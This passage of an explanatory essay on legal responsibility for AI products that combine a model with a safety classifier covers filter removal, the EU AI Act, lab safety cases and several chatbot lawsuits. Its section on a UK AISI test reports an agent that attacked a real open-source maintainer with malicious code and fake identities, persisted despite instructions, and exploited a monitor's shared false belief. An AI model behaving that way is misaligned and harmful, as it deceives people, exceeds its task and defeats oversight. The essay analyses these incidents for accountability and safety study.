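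### When a builder removes the filter

If D or C supplied a filter with a clear warning about the risk and B switched it off, B should answer first for harm the filter would probably have stopped. An investigator can test whether the filter would have stopped the harm by running the harmful conversation through it. If the filter would have let the conversation through, B made a poor decision but did not cause this harm by switching the filter off.

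D keeps its own duties because it can foresee that people will remove inconvenient safeguards. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 43% of command-line users have written rules so broad that they allow almost any command. Anthropic responded by making auto mode ignore such rules. It also lets administrators add actions that auto mode should never approve. But a classifier enforces these "hard" prohibitions, so their enforcement is less certain than R's comparison of two numbers.

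When D releases a model with open weights, B downloads it and runs it on its own computers, so D cannot watch for misuse, force an update, keep a classifier switched on or recall the copies. B must supply the missing safeguards and is the only party that can monitor them. D still answers for what it said about the model and for testing it before release, when it should have assumed that some people would use the model without a filter.

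Usage terms only partly settle these questions. Developers' terms commonly forbid customers from bypassing safeguards and make customers responsible for checking outputs before relying on them. Open licences such as Apache 2.0 provide software "as is", without warranties. Such terms can help D in a dispute with B, but someone hurt by B's product never agreed to them.

### Article 25 of the EU AI Act

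Under the EU AI Act, the "provider" of a high-risk system has most of the duties, including managing risk, keeping documentation and designing the system so that people can oversee it. Software that ranks job applicants is generally high-risk. If B builds such a product from D's model and C's classifier and sells it under its own name, B is the provider from the start, much as M is the manufacturer of the car.

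Article 25 covers companies that take over or change an existing system. A company becomes the provider if it does any of the following:

- It puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market, although a contract can divide the duties differently.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of another AI system so that the system becomes high-risk.

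Suppose D sells a general chat assistant, and a recruitment agency starts using it to rank applicants. The agency becomes the provider under the third rule. D is no longer the provider of that system, but it must give the agency the necessary information, technical access and help. D doesn't have this duty if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its assistant into a high-risk system. A sentence in D's usage terms can therefore leave the agency with all the provider's duties and much less of the information it needs to fulfil them.

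Switching off a filter may count as a substantial modification, depending mainly on whether the original provider planned for the change when it assessed the system and whether the system still meets the Act's requirements without the filter. A customer who removed a filter that the original assessment depended on would probably become the provider, but a customer who used an off switch probably would not if the provider had included the switch and tested the system with the filter on and off.

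Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to make written agreements with its suppliers, specifying the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. B could use such an agreement to obtain C's error rates and notice of D's updates. Suppliers of free, open-source tools other than general-purpose AI models are exempt. C would therefore owe B no agreement if it released its classifier free under an open-source licence, but D would still owe one for an open-weight general-purpose model.

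B cannot yet rely on these rules. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment until 2 December 2027, and for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, until 2 August 2028. Even then, how much B, C and D each owe a victim will still depend on liability law and their contracts, not on Article 25.

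### Safety cases at AI laboratories

A large AI company that supplies both model and classifier can use a safety case to record who is responsible for which claim. Buhl, Sett and colleagues argued in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that safety cases could help companies regulate themselves and governments regulate companies. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing certain advanced training runs. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and said that new capabilities make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI was still working on a framework for these practices.

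OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes how the company combines several layers of safeguards. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. The review covers the safeguards as well as the model, according to a summary in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

The argument has to change at each stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating the model and monitoring it. Once staff use the model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's source code, so OpenAI relies more on the model's own behaviour, classifiers and monitoring. After release, OpenAI also investigates suspicious accounts. A classifier that was a secondary protection during research may become essential later, and evidence gathered during research may not be enough after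 release.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. This makes it clear who accepts the remaining risk, but everyone involved belongs to the organisation that wants to release the model. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules, so these roles may change.

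Outsiders are gaining some access to these systems. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would independently assess its models, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangements cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. These arrangements are closer to the independent assessment in UL 4600 than to type approval, because OpenAI can proceed without an authority accepting the evidence.

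OpenAI releases system cards with the results of capability and safety tests on its most advanced models, and it discloses some incidents. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and the Safety Advisory Group settles any disagreement, according to 日本時事新聞. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses and reduces severe risks under EU and Californian rules. B can learn from these documents how a model performed and what process OpenAI followed. A safety case would also have to explain why those results are good enough and which assumptions they depend on.

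A safety case also covers only the risks and the system it was written for. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which compares AI developers' safety cases with those in older safety-critical industries, notes that the developers' cases often concentrate on catastrophic risks. An argument that a model will not help anyone build a weapon does not show that it ranks job applicants fairly or deletes the right files. Even a complete safety case from OpenAI would cover the model only with OpenAI's own safeguards. If B connects that model to new tools or puts a different classifier in front of it, B has to write its own claim about the combination and name someone to answer for it.

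## Claims and incidents where a filter and a model were both involved

Courts have decided very little about products like B's, and most disputes so far involve allegations untested at trial. In the simplest case to reach a decision, an airline tried to avoid responsibility for its own chatbot.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

After a grandmother's death in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It answered that customers could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The answer was wrong, but it linked to a page with the correct policy, which did not allow claims after travel.

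In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation over information its chatbot gave, and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission".

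The airline also argued that Moffatt could have followed the link. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of a website more than another, so B can't expect a correct page elsewhere to excuse a wrong answer. Air Canada gave no information about how its chatbot worked, and Moffatt won without knowing whether the answer came from a written script or a learned model. The decision does not bind other courts, and it does not settle whether the airline could recover the money from whoever supplied the software.

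### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a Florida teenager, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots imitate fictional characters and other people. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Order* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let nearly all of Garcia's claims proceed. At that stage a judge must assume the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so Conway did not rule on what had happened.

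The defendants argued that the app was a service, not a product. Conway allowed Garcia to bring a product claim over the app's design but not over what the characters wrote, because American courts generally do not treat words or ideas as products. The design choices at issue included the lack of an age check, the lack of a way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and the human mannerisms programmed into the characters. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of these alleged defects.

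Under this distinction, a missing or badly designed filter in a hybrid pipeline falls on the product side, while the sentence the model wrote is closer to an idea. Lawyers may therefore target the filter even when the model produced the harmful words. The division isn't entirely clear, since a company can also train a model to behave in a certain way, and the human mannerisms counted as design.

The defendants also argued that the US Constitution's protection of free speech barred the whole case. Conway was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the model's output was speech.

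Google was in a position much like D's. *Google, AI firm must face lawsuit filed by a mother* (The Star, 2025) reports Google's statement that it had not created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it". Conway applied the component parts doctrine. If Character Technologies had only used technology similar to what Google had published, Google would have supplied no component. But Garcia alleged that the underlying model was invented and first built at Google, and that the app could not have run without Google's specialised processors. Conway held that these allegations were enough to support a claim that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app.

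The allegation about the model is the stronger of the two. Processors affect how fast a chatbot answers but have little to do with what it tells a lonely teenager, and making every cloud provider responsible for its customers' products would go too far. Conway distinguished an earlier case in which a supplier designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn and the court found no substantial participation. A trial might have shown which of those situations was closer to Google's.

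Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that a court filing of 7 January 2026 showed Garcia had settled with Character.AI, its founders and Google before trial. The defendants also settled four other cases. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* reports that the court dismissed Garcia's lawsuit but gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause. That period ended in April, and there is no sign that anyone reopened the case.

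In May 2025 a Character.AI spokesperson told reporters that the platform had measures to prevent "conversations about self-harm". The case settled without a court establishing whether those measures existed when Sewell was using the app or, if they did, why they had not worked.

### Raine v. OpenAI

The filter is central to the case over Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. *Raine v. OpenAI, First Amended Complaint* includes claims for defective design, failure to warn and negligence.

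According to Adam's parents, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content while the conversations continued. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* gives the alleged confidence scores, which were over 50% for 181 messages and over 90% for 23 of those. If these scores were accurate probabilities, at least about 100 of the 181 messages concerned self-harm (23 × 0.9 + 158 × 0.5). Classifier scores are often not accurate probabilities, so a court would need OpenAI's test data to know what 50% meant.

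The parents also allege that the last image Adam sent scored 0% for risk, Courthouse News reports. By their account, the classifier detected danger for months while OpenAI did too little about it, and then the classifier missed the danger on the last day. A check that scores each message by itself can easily do this because it ignores earlier messages. Uber's test car had a similar weakness, since it discarded Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions each time it changed her label.

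In October 2025 the family amended its complaint to allege that OpenAI relaxed safeguards against conversations about self-harm in the months before Adam's death (Ostrovsky, 2025). The family's lawyers say in *News Alert* (2025) that OpenAI did this twice to increase engagement, and that the legal theory has changed from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In a November 2025 filing, it said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts going back years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* adds that OpenAI accuses Adam of breaking its terms of use and deliberately working around the safety filters. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson,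 replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to Carrier Management (2025).

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have issued a verdict in the case or ruled in any similar case on what flagged messages prove.

### A flag without a consequence

In a design-defect claim, the flags would help the family propose a safer alternative. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the parents say that OpenAI could already stop dangerous conversations and used this technology on requests for copyrighted material. If so, the safer design would mostly involve connecting two systems OpenAI had already built, one that flagged messages and one that stopped conversations. A rule that brought in a human reviewer after three messages scoring over 90% would have done so before the other 20 such messages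 were sent.

The main drawback of such a rule is false alarms, since novelists and nurses would also trigger it. Ending the conversation abruptly could also make things worse for somebody in distress. OpenAI can argue that pointing Adam to help was the right response to a flag. The dispute would then be whether the hundredth referral was still adequate when the earlier ones had changed nothing.

It is harder to say whether the flags prove that OpenAI knew about Adam. One of Garcia's claims against Google required actual knowledge of wrongdoing. In the *Garcia* order, Conway cited a case in which a bank's failure to act on red flags in a customer's account did not prove that it knew of a fraud. In another case, the claim could proceed because the bank's own investigator had examined the accounts and quickly concluded that something was unusual. On this reasoning, 377 automatic scores that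 nobody read would be weak evidence of OpenAI's knowledge, and one score that an employee reviewed would be much stronger. The bank cases came from a different area of law, and California courts need not follow them.

A score that OpenAI's systems recorded during the conversation shows what information the company had at the time. If somebody ran the same message through the classifier later, the score shows only what information the company could have had.

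Negligence requires less, because a company can be careless about a danger it should have noticed. Conway found that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care, since the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and could control it. In Adam's case, flags would make it difficult for OpenAI to call the danger unforeseeable and would show that it had a chance to step in.

Companies have an incentive not to scan their conversations, because a company that never scans has no flags for a lawyer to find, just as L lowers its risk by not looking at R's output. Design-defect claims weaken this incentive, because they do not depend on what the company knew, and a jury could treat the absence of any scan as the defect. But courts should be careful not to put a company at greater legal risk for using an imperfect classifier than for using none.

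OpenAI supplied both the filter and the model, so the family does not have to separate the filter's role from the model's. If C had supplied the classifier and B the app, C could point to the 377 flags, and B would have to explain what it had done with them. But C would have to explain why its classifier scored one image at 0%. Briefly's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people* quotes OpenAI as acknowledging that its classifier sometimes "underestimates the severity of what it's seeing". If C knew its classifier had this flaw, it would need to tell B before B relied on the scores.

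### The UK AI Security Institute's test

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. It had deliberately switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and given the agents internet access. One agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

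UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, accepts that the institute's own choices partly enabled this behaviour. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and nothing was monitoring the test as it ran. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable without going beyond its task. But agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had everything they needed, so the mistake cannot fully explain the behaviour.

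The numbers also suggest that the model mattered. Agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in these shares of their runs:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 (3%) |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 |

If Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally prone to this, a split at least this lopsided against Mythos 5 would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. That calculation assumes independent runs, but the runs were not fully independent because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

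AISI and Anthropic each published a further analysis on 23 October. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) holds that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves, and then examines the model's part. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) opens by noting that internet access was on and that the safeguards Anthropic deploys with its general-release models were off. Anthropic still called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Its first statement, in August, had concentrated on how to evaluate capable agents safely, as quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

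AISI's full investigation used replays much like those in the cyclist's case. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the task in a simulation just before the attack and edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack every time, even though it usually said, when asked directly, that this would harm a real person. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 runs.

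These replays are good evidence that the model's behaviour didn't result from a simple misunderstanding. They don't show how much difference the missing filter made, because Järviniemi and colleagues kept the cyber classifiers off throughout. A replay with the classifiers on would help measure that difference.

The two organisations disagree about why newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the possible explanations as improved training or awareness of being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues think awareness may explain part of the improvement in one newer Claude model. If they are right, good test results are weaker evidence of what the model would do for B's customers.

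The investigation also raises a problem for filters that read a model's reasoning. Mythos 5 often justified its actions by wrongly concluding that its targets were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of an earlier incident, in which the same kind of reasoning would probably have kept a monitor from flagging the model. This is a common-cause failure, because the same false belief leads the model to act and the monitor to approve.

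AISI combined the parts and removed the filter, so under the division of duties for language model systems it answers first for whatever the filter would have stopped. Anthropic answers for how the model behaved without the filter. Both have largely accepted this, which is easier because no injured person is seeking compensation from either of them. AISI has since tightened its controls on internet access and added monitoring that can block actions during a test.

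### The same cases under the EU directive

All four cases came too early for the new EU rules. If the rules had applied, the likely results would be:

| Case | Failure type | Who answered or faced the claim | Likely result under the directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moffatt | The chatbot contradicted a written policy, and nothing compared the two | Air Canada | No claim, because the directive does not cover purely financial loss |
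| Garcia | Nobody had ensured that age and content checks were in place (alleged) | Character Technologies, its founders and Google | A stronger claim against the company, and a weaker one against Google |
| Raine | The response to flags was inadequate, and the classifier missed an image (alleged) | OpenAI and Sam Altman | A stronger claim against OpenAI, but none against Altman as an executive |
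| AISI test | The model chose a harmful route after testers had removed the filter | AISI and Anthropic, in public reports | No claim, because there was no damage |

Moffatt would still have a claim under ordinary contract or negligence law.

The directive treats software as a product, but not information. Garcia would therefore not have to argue that the app is a product, though Character Technologies could still say that her complaint was really about words rather than software. Google would be liable only if it had supplied a defective component. A model with a dangerous tendency might count as defective, but reliable processors would not.

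The flags would help the Raine family make their claim plausible enough for a court to order OpenAI to disclose its thresholds and any record of human review. The directive's special factor for products meant to prevent damage also fits a self-harm classifier better than it fits R's layer. A classifier that raises hundreds of flags without an adequate response is like a smoke alarm that detects smoke but doesn't sound. OpenAI could again point to its referrals, and the court would weigh them.

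Adam's alleged breach of the terms of use would probably carry less weight. Foreseeable use under the directive can include misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, and its introductory paragraphs mention the behaviour of children. A court could still reduce compensation because of the injured person's own fault. The allegation of intentional misconduct would also matter less because the directive provides only for compensation, while in the United States such misconduct can support punitive damages.

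### Where the driving analogy fails

Unlike the cyclist, who had no influence over what L's component learned or which path it picked, a chatbot's user helps to steer it with every message. On Character.AI, users could also create characters by writing a name and description, although Garcia alleged that the characters relied mainly on the company's programming and training data. Companies can therefore blame users in a way that M cannot blame the cyclist, sometimes rightly. That argument is weakest when the user is a child and the product's classifier has been flagging the conversation for months.

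This also makes replays less useful. Investigators can change R's limit and see that the car stays behind the bicycle. If they change one of ChatGPT's answers to Adam, they cannot find out how he would have responded, even though the transcript records what both sides wrote much more completely than a car's log records a street.

Psychological harm has no moment of impact and often has several possible causes. According to Garcia's complaint, Sewell's therapist diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder but, not knowing about the app, thought social media was the cause. OpenAI similarly relies on Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts. A pre-existing illness does not rule out a second cause, but it gives the defendant an argument about causation that M lacks when its car hits a cyclist. The EU directive covers damage to psychological health only if it is medically recognised, so months of distress without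 a diagnosis may bring no compensation.

No authority had to approve these chatbots before the public could use them, either. The nearest equivalent for Character.AI was an age rating, which until August 2024 described the app as suitable for children aged 12 and over. Garcia alleged that Google had refused to release an earlier chatbot model, LaMDA, citing its safety and fairness policies, and that the engineers who wanted to release it then left to found Character Technologies. A company's internal review binds only that company, whereas a refusal of type approval would still have applied to the product after its makers moved to another company.

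Courts also have no settled standard for chatbots comparable to that of the competent and careful driver. Most jurors have driven a car and can judge an overtake beside a pothole, but far fewer have had to decide what to say to a suicidal teenager. Even experts may disagree about when a chatbot should keep talking, refer the person to a helpline or alert someone else.
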